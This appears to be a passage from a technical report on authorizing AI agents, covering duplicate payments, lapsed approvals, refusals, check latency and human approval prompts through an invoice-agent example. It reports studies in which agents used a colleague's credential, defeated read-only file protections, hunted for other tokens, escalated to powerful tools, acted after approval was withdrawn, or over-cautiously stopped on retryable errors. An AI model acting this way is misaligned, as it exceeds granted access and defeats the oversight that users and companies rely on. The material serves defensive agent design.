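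Suppose the clerk logs in at 9 a.m. and the invoice agent starts on 40 payments, for which the clerk has approved a total of $100,000. It has made 17 of them, worth $57,800, when access fails partway through the next one. To resume safely, it needs a record of five things:

| What to save | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed actions | 17 payments, each with a receipt number | The agent repeats some payments or leaves some out |
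| The pending action, with its exact arguments | $4,200 for invoice 1182, to the account on file | The agent reconstructs the payment and gets a detail wrong |
| How far the pending action got | Sent, no reply received | The agent treats an unknown result as a failure |
| The approval that covered it | The clerk's 9 a.m. approval, with the invoice and bank details as they stood then | The agent can't tell whether the approval still applies |
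| What remains of any limit | $38,000, after setting aside $4,200 for the pending payment | The agent starts again with the full $100,000 |

Software outside the model should keep this record. A model's own summary is a poor substitute. *Always-On Agents* warns that condensing an agent's memory can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. The software should write each entry before it sends the call, because a crash could prevent it from doing so afterward. It should leave the access token out of the record so that a thief can't steal it from there.

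### How a fresh token can pay a supplier twice

Single-use tokens don't prevent duplicate payments. In the invoice example, a duplicate could happen like this:

1. The clerk approves the $4,200 payment, and the agent receives a token that works once.
2. The payments service makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives.
3. The agent regains access, finds the payment listed as unfinished and requests it again.
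4. The authorization server issues a fresh token, because it only tracks whether the old one has been used.
5. The agent pays the supplier another $4,200.

Xu, Fan and colleagues call this failure *semantic replay* in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026). To test how often it might occur, they gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the result of each uncertain. The models proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs.

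| Why the result was uncertain | Runs in which the model proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The reply was ambiguous | 31% |
| The task was delegated or restarted | 24% |

Every run had an uncertain result, so these figures greatly overstate how often a working agent would repeat a payment. If one reply in 1,000 were lost and the agent repeated 58% of those payments, about one payment in 1,700 would go out twice. At 40 payments a month, that is one duplicate every three and a half years, though an outage could cause several at once.

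CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, prevents duplicates by keeping a durable record of each approval. The record ties together the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run:

1. When the agent requests an approved action, CapLease creates a record marked *issued*. If the agent requests the same action under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record back.
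2. Just before the call, CapLease marks the record *prepared* and creates an operation identifier from it. Only one worker can make this change, even if several try at once.
3. The agent sends the identifier with the call. If no reply arrives, it retries with the same identifier, whatever token it now holds.
4. A service that recognizes the identifier returns the earlier result without repeating the action. CapLease then marks the record *committed*.

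If the user approved an action b times, these steps are meant to guarantee that:

effects ≤ calls admitted ≤ authorizations issued ≤ b

The first part of this guarantee depends on the service. CapLease can stop the agent from starting a second payment, but it can't detect whether a call with no reply took effect. If the payments service ignores the identifier, a retry can still pay twice, as happened when the researchers tested such a service.

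CapLease prevented every duplicate when services honored the identifier, including in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points. Ordinary single-use tokens allowed a fresh authorization for all 4,036 repeated requests. Progent and two other systems that check whether an action is permitted also allowed every repeat they were tested on, because they don't record how often an approval has been used. CapLease added 0.92 milliseconds per action on average.

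A company can get this protection without CapLease. Xu and colleagues also built an ordinary server database with the same records and rules, and it worked equally well. The invoice agent's existing limit of one payment per invoice could provide much of the protection, as long as the policy check counts a payment with an unknown result as already made.

The record also has to make it possible to identify a repeated action when the new call looks different from the original. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of calls that looked different but had the same effect. Their comparison rules failed to match about three of the pairs (0.9%), and wrongly matched none of another 324 pairs with different effects. For payments, including the invoice number avoids most of this difficulty, because it distinguishes a retry from a second legitimate payment, which may be for the same amount to the same supplier.

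A second approval prompt can undo the protection against paying twice. If the clerk approves a new request for the $4,200 payment, CapLease will treat that approval as permission for another payment. The prompt should warn that the first payment may have gone through.

If the payments service doesn't support operation identifiers, the agent should look up invoice 1182 in the service's payment history before retrying. If the history doesn't show whether the payment went through, the agent should leave it for the clerk. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) describes a similar approach in a platform that runs agents across cloud servers and personal devices. The platform reuses the results of completed actions and suspends automatic retries when an action's outcome is uncertain and repeating it would be unsafe. In tests that interrupted the platform's workers, logging operations reduced duplicate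 file entries from six per task to none. It added an average of 0.93 seconds to uninterrupted tasks.

### Checking that the approval still holds

Preventing a duplicate doesn't help if the original approval has lapsed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which a service checks authority at the moment it makes a change permanent. At least one complete and current approval must then cover the exact action, and the facts behind that approval must still be true.

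A single approval has to meet every condition, because separate checks can each pass on a different approval when neither is valid. Suppose the clerk approves invoice 1182 at $4,000. The supplier corrects it to $4,200, and the clerk approves the new version but then withdraws that second approval. A check for an approval that hasn't been withdrawn passes because of the first approval, and a check for one that matches the current invoice passes because of the second. Together, the checks would allow a payment that the clerk doesn't currently approve.

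Similar failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't properly cover what the software did. In 12, the software went beyond the approval from the start. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something relevant changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

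Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when their authority changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the status in the rest. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when the service didn't enforce the rule.

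| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The "no signal" column is a harsh test for all the models, since they had no way to discover 22 of the 36 changes. In the last column, which is more informative, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status in 34 of its 36 runs. The other models checked in half of theirs or fewer, so having a status tool helped them little.

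A notice worked much better, but it can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. The service therefore also has to check whether changes are authorized. A version with this check allowed no unauthorized changes, but that result was guaranteed because the same rule both blocked and scored changes. More usefully, it refused no legitimate changes in runs where nothing had been withdrawn. The check added less than a millisecond.

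The check is more complicated when one service records the approval and another makes the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the payments service uses up the reservation as it pays. After the clerk withdraws approval, a reservation can remain usable for up to τ + 2ε, where τ is its lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. With a 30-second lifetime and clocks accurate to within a second, this is at most 32 seconds.

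The *Nexus* platform can also recheck permissions while a task is running. *Nexus* reports six pairs of runs that tested this. When the agent kept its permissions, the task could finish. When it lost them partway through, the system blocked its next write in all six cases, even though the agent had already made an authorized read.

Six commands on an emulator are too few to estimate how reliable this would be in practice, but the experiment does show that a system can hold work through a change of credentials without losing it. Holding commands is right after a suspected theft, when nobody can be sure who queued them. But pairing the device again restores trust only in the device. If the commands have waited overnight, the system should also check that each one is still approved before running it.

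### What agents do when a call fails

An agent may respond to a failed call by switching to a more powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose unnecessarily powerful tools, and found that most of the 11 models examined did. Failed calls made this considerably more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did best, choosing such a tool in fewer than 10% of cases.

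Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios gives the agent three standard tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool works, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). One of them, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when nothing failed. When the temporary errors occurred, it used one in 56.6% of scenarios before it had tried all the standard tools.

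The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they told the models to use the least privilege necessary and, after a failure, to retry at the same privilege level first. In the other, they labeled each tool to show how powerful it was. The table gives results for the five larger models.

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | Instruction | Instruction and labels | Finished without one: no guidance | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
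|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The models tried more of the standard tools first, but often moved on to a powerful one after each standard tool had failed once. The benchmark's main score doesn't reflect this, because it counts a powerful tool only if the agent uses it before trying all the standard ones. For DeepSeek, labels cut that score from 18.6% to 5.7%, while the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

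Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This was safe but left about 80% of the tasks unfinished when a simple retry would have worked. The instruction's mention of retrying helped this model.

Prompts helped less in a separate test on the same benchmark. Tu and Tu found that telling a small model about privilege reduced its use of overly powerful tools from 45.2% to 41.2%, or from 45.0% to 37.9% after training. Withholding powerful tools unless the task needs them is more dependable.

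### When another credential is within reach

The riskiest response to a rejected credential is to use someone else's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task. The agent began searching the computer's settings and files for other access tokens without asking permission. The user hadn't offered those tokens, and they might have been issued for a different task.

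In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often agents act overeagerly. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user and the computer from that point. The simulated user asked the agent to submit its code for review. The service then rejected the agent's credential, and a valid credential belonging to a named colleague was stored nearby.

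Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate, but with so few cases, the differences between the three models could be due to chance. In one session, DeepSeek noted that switching accounts might be risky and did it anyway. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, DeepSeek used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

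These rates may understate how often this happens, because in some sessions the agent never came across the credential. Even a 1% rate would be serious for a company that runs thousands of tasks, since the records would show the colleague doing something the agent did. The surest protection is to store other people's credentials where the agent can't read them.

The same study shows how much a clear rule can help. In another scenario, the agent had to change a file and received an error saying the file was read-only. The models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, often describing it as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo then added a written rule against changing read-only files or their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

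### Four ways to respond to a refusal

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a permission system that lets the user choose how an agent should respond when it is denied access. Suppose the invoice agent tries to open a supplier's contract on the shared drive:

| Mode | What happens | Who decides on the new permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent tells the clerk what it needs, and the clerk sets the permission | The clerk |
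| Skip | The agent suggests a way to work without the contract or asks how to proceed | Nobody, since the agent gets no new permission |
| Infer | A model drafts the permission and waits for the clerk to approve it | The clerk, using the model's draft |
| YOLO | A model drafts the permission and grants it, and the agent tries again | The model |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, as long as the user creates the permissions by hand. Infer saves the clerk some work, but planted instructions could influence the draft, and a hurried clerk might not notice that it is too broad. YOLO's only protection is a log of the permissions the agent gave itself. Sharma and Grossman recommend it only for experiments or where a later audit is enough.

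They demonstrated the system with two case studies but didn't measure how much work each mode completes. For the invoice agent, Skip is the best choice overnight, and Ask is better once the clerk is back. In either mode, the agent should look only for ways to work without the contract, never for another way to open it.

AC4A also identifies which part of the needed access is missing. If an agent needs calendar entries for January and February but has permission only for January, the user's dashboard can show that February is missing. The user is then less likely to grant access to the whole calendar just to let the agent continue.

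### Designing a refusal

An agent can recover from a refusal more easily if it knows the reason. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in which an attacker had interfered. The agent safely completed 9 tasks with a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when the agent also used the reason to make a new plan.

The reason given for an access failure should show whether retrying could work and whom the agent can ask. The retry limits below are starting points based on judgment.

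| Reason for the refusal | What the message should include | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | That the same call may work later | Retry up to three times with the same operation identifier, waiting longer each time |
| Expired token | That the token has expired | Renew it once, and stop using the service if that fails |
| Missing permission | The exact permission and who can grant it | Ask once, then work on something else |
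| Approval no longer valid | What has changed since the approval | Ask for a new approval that shows the change |
| Forbidden action | That nobody can approve it during this task | Record it and move on |

An agent can keep working after a refusal if it has a permitted alternative. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result, but the owner had withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. The instructions named a separate test system as a fallback. After the refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. When the service didn't check for permission, the same models published to the live system in all 12 runs.

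Agents don't always find the permitted route. In the earlier service tests, each model received 42 refusals after which it could still finish the task by a permitted route, such as updating an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found the route 30 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it 16 times. Naming the route in the refusal is therefore safer than leaving the agent to look for it.

The task also needs an overall limit on refusals, since an agent that is refused repeatedly may be confused or under an attacker's control. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total and hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. The limit of three could be too strict for the invoice agent, because lacking permission for a single folder might cause three harmless refusals in a row. Counting repeated refusals for the same missing permission as one would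 avoid this.

When the agent has to stop, it should stop between invoices. If it has recorded a match in the ledger but can't make the payment, it should mark that invoice as unpaid so nobody mistakes the match for a completed payment. It should then give the clerk a list of the payments it has made, those with an unknown result and those it hasn't started. The company's software should revoke the payments grant if the clerk won't be back soon.

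When the clerk returns and restores access, the agent should first find out whether the $4,200 payment went through. If it did, the agent records the receipt. If it didn't, the agent checks the invoice and bank details against the clerk's approval and retries with the payment's original identifier. It can then start on the remaining 22 payments, with $38,000 left to spend.

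## What checking every call costs in time and completed work

Checking every call adds a short delay to each one and sometimes blocks the call. The delays usually add up to seconds in a task that lasts hours. Blocked calls disrupt the work more, because the agent has to try another way, ask for help or leave work undone.

### Where the time goes in one call

A full check can have five steps, though few systems use them all.

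| Step | What it gains | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the token locally | Confirms the token's issuer, scopes and expiry | A short calculation |
| Ask the issuer about the token | Reveals a revocation before the token expires | A network trip |
| Evaluate the policy | Enforces limits on details such as recipients and amounts | Looking up facts and applying rules |
| Record the decision | Lets someone trace the call later | Signing and storing the record |
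| Ask a model to judge the call | May catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for | Waiting for the model's answer |

The authorization server signs each token with a private key, and in local validation the service verifies that signature with a public key it already has. This check normally takes well under a millisecond and works even when the authorization server is down, but it can't detect a revoked token.

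In remote validation, which OAuth calls token introspection, the service checks with the authorization server that the token is still active. Suppose the invoice agent is making its 40 payments over half an hour, one every 45 seconds, when the clerk notices a forged invoice and revokes the payments grant. If the service validates 15-minute tokens locally, up to 20 more payments could go through. With remote validation, it would reject the next payment. Remote checks on all 40 payments would add two seconds in total, assuming each takes 50 milliseconds.

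Checking a call against a policy can take almost no time. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 ms per decision for a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. This probably excludes the network trip to the gateway, since that alone usually takes longer.

A hosted service is slower. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) timed 1,000 requests in each of several setups of the Open Agent Passport system. The hosted version took a median of 53 ms, again excluding the network trip from the agent. It spent about 20 ms looking up the agent's credential, 15 ms evaluating the policy, 10 ms signing the decision and 8 ms handling the web request. The local version was slower still, at 174 ms, because each check ran in a separate Python process. A company that runs its checks locally should therefore keep the checking program running between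 calls.

Uchibeke's service saves the audit record after it returns its decision, so the agent avoids waiting another 9 ms per call. A crash before the record is saved could leave a payment with no record. Saving the record first would be safer, and would add only 1.8 seconds to the invoice task for all 200 records.

The system in Liu (2026), *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, keeps its records in memory, which is faster but doesn't protect them from a crash. Its checks and records added about 0.3 ms to a typical file copy, and its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 runs.

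Checking a call with a model takes much longer than checking it with a rule. A small hosted model might take 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin answering, but this range is an assumption, and the real time depends on the model, provider and prompt length. Uchibeke gives 50 to 200 ms for a screening call but cites no measurement. In Kodathala's tests, calls to the 15 models acting as agents took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

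### What checks add to the invoice task

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly a system called FORGE made decisions while 32 agents used it at once. FORGE applies written rules to each call and the events that led up to it. For example, it can block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both confidential data and untrusted text. The median decision took 0.19 ms at the policy server and 0.72 ms when measured from the agent's software.

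The table applies these figures to all 200 calls in the invoice task.

| Check | Time per call | Total for 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, decision only | Up to 0.03 ms | Up to 6 ms |
| FORGE, from the agent's side | 0.72 ms | 0.14 seconds |
| Open Agent Passport, hosted | 53 ms | 10.6 seconds |
| Open Agent Passport, local | 174 ms | 35 seconds |
| Small hosted model, assumed | 0.6 to 1.0 seconds | 2 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds |

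Kodathala, Uchibeke, Liu, and Palumbo and colleagues measured systems they had built, and Uchibeke founded the company behind Open Agent Passport. Even if hosted checks took ten times as long as reported, they would add less than two minutes to six hours of work. At the reported speed, about 11,000 hosted checks take as long as one 10-minute wait for the clerk.

The list of tools a gateway shows the agent can matter more than its checks. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven third-party gateways using GPT-5.4. Some put every tool's description in the agent's prompt, while the rest let the agent search for tools.

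| Gateway design | Average task time with no irrelevant tools | With 1,500 irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|
| Shows every tool | 20.8 seconds | 64.1 seconds |
| Lets the agent search | 30.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

The irrelevant tools added 43 seconds per task to the first design, about as long as 800 hosted checks take. Each task ran only once per setup, so small differences between gateways may be due to chance, but this difference is large. It suggests that a short list of permitted tools can save time as well as limit damage, provided the gateway hides the tools the agent may not use.

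### When machine delay matters

Delays grow quickly when many agents share a checker that is close to full capacity. Suppose a checker handles one call at a time and takes an average of s seconds for each. If it is busy for a fraction u of the time and calls arrive at random, a standard approximation for the average response time, including the wait in line, is:

s / (1 - u)

At 53 ms per decision, the checker can make about 19 decisions a second. With 1,000 invoice agents each making one call every 108 seconds, it would be busy about half the time and take about 0.1 seconds to respond on average. With 1,900 agents, it would be busy 93% of the time and take about 0.8 seconds on average.

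Real services handle many calls at once, so their limits are higher. In a replay of recorded requests, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second. It would probably be slower in use, because the replay left out recording new events. Uchibeke tested only about 1,000 simultaneous checks and says larger deployments need their own tests.

In Uchibeke's tests, 99% of hosted checks finished within 77 ms and 99% of local checks within 358 ms. A task with 200 calls has an 87% chance of including at least one check from the slowest 1%, but even a third of a second is a trivial delay for the invoice agent.

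If one check in 1,000 hung until a 30-second timeout, about 18% of invoice runs would have at least one hung check. When several workers must all finish before the agent can continue, one hung check delays the whole group.

An unreachable policy service can stop the agent. Open Agent Passport refuses every call when it can't reach a decision, unless the operator changes that setting. A ten-minute outage would block five or six of the invoice agent's calls. If the agent treated these as ordinary refusals instead of a temporary fault, it could reach a limit such as Claude Code's three refusals in a row and stop for the night.

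A company could let the agent keep reading data during an outage by validating tokens locally and using a saved copy of the policy. Payments should wait, because the saved copy might be out of date.

### What a refusal costs

Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on a team of agents that look up drug-safety information. The policy required the agents to register before querying a government database, but they often skipped this step. FORGE refused 40 calls in 15 runs. Each time, the agent registered and tried again, and all 15 runs reached the right answer. The average run took 67.3 seconds, up from 59.4. If the refusals caused the whole increase, each one added about three seconds, which is thousands of times as long as the check itself took.

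Such delays affect only some runs, so the median can understate them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, one FORGE policy raised the median run time by about 6% but the average by 30%.

The loss of completed work can be much larger. The table shows how GPT-4o did on AgentDojo when its software repeated the user's request after each set of tool results. The provenance policy checks whether the details of an action, such as its recipient, come from a trusted source. The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content.

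| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model-chosen list of tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

Agents completed 29 percentage points less work under the information-flow policy than under the provenance policy, and the difference in attacks was small enough to be due to chance. The information-flow policy would be useless for the invoice agent, which has to read outside mail before it can pay anyone.

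A simple list of approved recipients can also block legitimate work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway refused one user's first payment to a new recipient, which cut completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 80%. One payment could cause such a large drop only because the test had very few distinct tasks. No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so on these tasks the gateway lowered completion without preventing any successful attacks. The invoice agent can pay only suppliers on file, so the clerk will likewise have to handle a new supplier's first payment.

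### Whether a refusal can help the agent succeed

Another test of FORGE appears to show that refusals improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues used τ²-Bench, in which an agent acts as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. Three models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times with FORGE and four times without. The models had the company's written rules in both cases, but only FORGE enforced them.

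FORGE refused at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those (76%). In retail, the agent succeeded in 108 of the 131 runs with a refusal (82%). These results show that an agent can recover from a refusal, but we would need to compare them with unchecked runs to show that the refusals helped.

For that comparison, the researchers sorted each task-model pair by whether FORGE had refused anything in the pair's four checked runs.

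| Group | Combinations of task and model | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one refusal | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no refusals | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Airline, all | 150 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail, at least one refusal | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no refusals | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Retail, all | 342 | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The 31-point gain in the first row may mislead because it comes from sorting runs by what happened during them. An agent is refused only if it gets far enough to attempt a forbidden call, so the runs with refusals may be ones that were otherwise going well. The airline figures are consistent with this. By subtraction, the other 64 checked runs in the first group succeeded 40 times (63%), compared with 76% for the runs with a refusal. The explanation given with each refusal may also have helped, and the two effects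 can't be separated with these data.

The rows for all tasks avoid this problem because they don't depend on the sorting. In those rows, the gain was 6.8 points for the airline and 1.1 for retail. If every run were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 2 to 11 points for the airline and -1 to 4 for retail, so the retail result is compatible with no effect. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so both intervals are rough. The airline result also varied by model, from a gain of 14.5 points for GPT-5.2 to a loss of 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

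FORGE therefore probably helped with the airline tasks, likely because of how they are scored. The benchmark mainly checks whether the company's records are correct at the end. An agent that cancels a reservation it should have kept fails the task, so blocking the cancellation removes a cause of failure. Cancellations that broke the airline's rules were the most common calls that FORGE refused in these tasks.

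The result applies only to checks that catch real mistakes and tell the agent what was wrong. On AgentDojo, the same software reduced completion because its policies refused legitimate calls. The invoice agent would benefit from a check that stops it from paying the wrong amount, as long as the ledger used for the check is correct. When testing such a check, the company should compare all the runs, including those with no refusals.

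### Saving time with caching, batching and lighter checks

A company can reduce delay by checking less often, but each way of doing so can allow a decision that is out of date.

| Shortcut | How it saves time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cache the token's status | Reuses the issuer's last answer | A revoked token keeps working |
| Cache a permission | Reuses an earlier decision to allow a call | A payment goes to a bank account the clerk has since corrected |
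| Cache a refusal | Reuses an earlier decision to block a call | The agent stays blocked after the clerk grants access |
| Batch several calls | Makes one request for all of them | The facts change before the last call runs |
| Check low-risk calls less | Skips the issuer or the model | The agent keeps reading files after someone revokes its token |

Caching saves the invoice agent very little time. If one five-minute cache covered all four services, the agent would need a new check only on every third call, or 67 in all. Skipping the other checks, at 53 ms each, would save about seven seconds over six hours, but it could delay a revocation by up to five minutes.

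An agent that reads 100 records a second gains much more from caching, because a one-second cache would remove about 99% of its checks and delay a revocation by no more than a second.

Delays from separate caches can also add up. Suppose one cache stores the authorization server's answer for five minutes, and another stores a policy decision based on that answer for five minutes. If the system makes the decision just before the answer expires, a revoked token could keep working for almost ten minutes.

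A cached decision should apply only to calls with the same relevant details. Permission to pay invoice 1181 must not carry over to invoice 1182, which has a different amount and perhaps a different recipient. Even an identical call can need a new decision. The invoice agent is allowed only one payment per invoice, so once it has paid, a second request to pay the same invoice should be refused. If the cache reused the first approval, the agent could pay the supplier twice.

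Submitting all 40 payments for one policy check would save about two seconds. The check could also cover the total amount. Uchibeke notes that checking each call separately can miss a large transfer split into small ones. The check should still return a separate decision for each payment, so that one bad invoice doesn't block the other 39. The last payment may run half an hour after the check, so the payments service also needs to do its own check when it pays.

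Lighter checks suit reads that would do little harm. The system should still record those reads, because later decisions may depend on them. For example, FORGE can block an email that would leak confidential data only if it has a record of the agent reading that data. If the company skipped the record to save time, the email would pass the check.

The company can validate tokens locally for the invoice agent's 160 non-payment calls and check those calls against a policy program that is always running. For each of the 40 payments, it can ask the issuer about the token, use a hosted policy check and save the record before the money moves. Those three steps take 50, 53 and 9 ms, so they would add about 4.5 seconds in total across the payments. Checks on the other calls should add less than a second. Caching payment decisions would save so little time that the company has no good reason to do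 it.

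## Deciding when a person must approve

Automated checks add seconds to a six-hour task, while waiting for one approval can add hours. So a company should ask a person only when the person can contribute something software can't, mostly knowledge of what the user meant. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name, which may have been someone else's, and tried to delete it. A policy would have had trouble catching this, but the user could have identified the right job in a few seconds.

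The case for requiring a person's approval is strongest when nobody can undo the action, because a review afterward comes too late. MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed at a conference in October about how often a person should be involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies have enough staff to involve someone at every step, and preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously.

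### How people respond to frequent prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a single action, but only 61% of the plans it presents before larger pieces of work.

Most single actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The lower rate for plans suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject a plan simply to get a different design.

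Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the commands to Claude Code's auto mode classifier. Two of the four combinations in the table were calculated by subtraction.

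| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain all the missed commands, since testers missed about 83% even early in a session.

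Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers were also working outside their own projects, and developers would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the evidence of fatigue convincing but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He also notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

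People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, compared with 54% for automated review and 40% for standing rules.

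These participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. That may be why they caught more than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks and the people were also different.

The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants didn't answer the remaining prompts more carefully.

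### How strict prompting can widen access

People who get too many approval prompts often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, prompts showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

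Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. A user might write one to avoid repeatedly approving the same harmless test, but the rule allows nearly everything, because a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

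Experienced users switch approval prompts off more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic research in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

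A strict default can therefore protect people less than a moderate one. Suppose that prompting for every action stops 80% of harmful actions, and a moderate default that rarely prompts stops 65%. If people leave the moderate default on but switch off the strict one in a quarter of sessions, the agent can do anything its credentials allow in those sessions, and the strict default stops only 60% of harmful actions overall (0.75 × 80%).

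The same could happen with the invoice agent. If the clerk had to approve all 200 calls, they might click "always allow" for the payments service to stop prompts about looking up past payments. The agent could then send money without approval. If the company instead let the agent read freely and required approval only for new payments, the clerk would have less reason to turn off those prompts.

### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

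A classifier can replace most prompts by judging each action against the user's instructions. Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands and calls to outside services through two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
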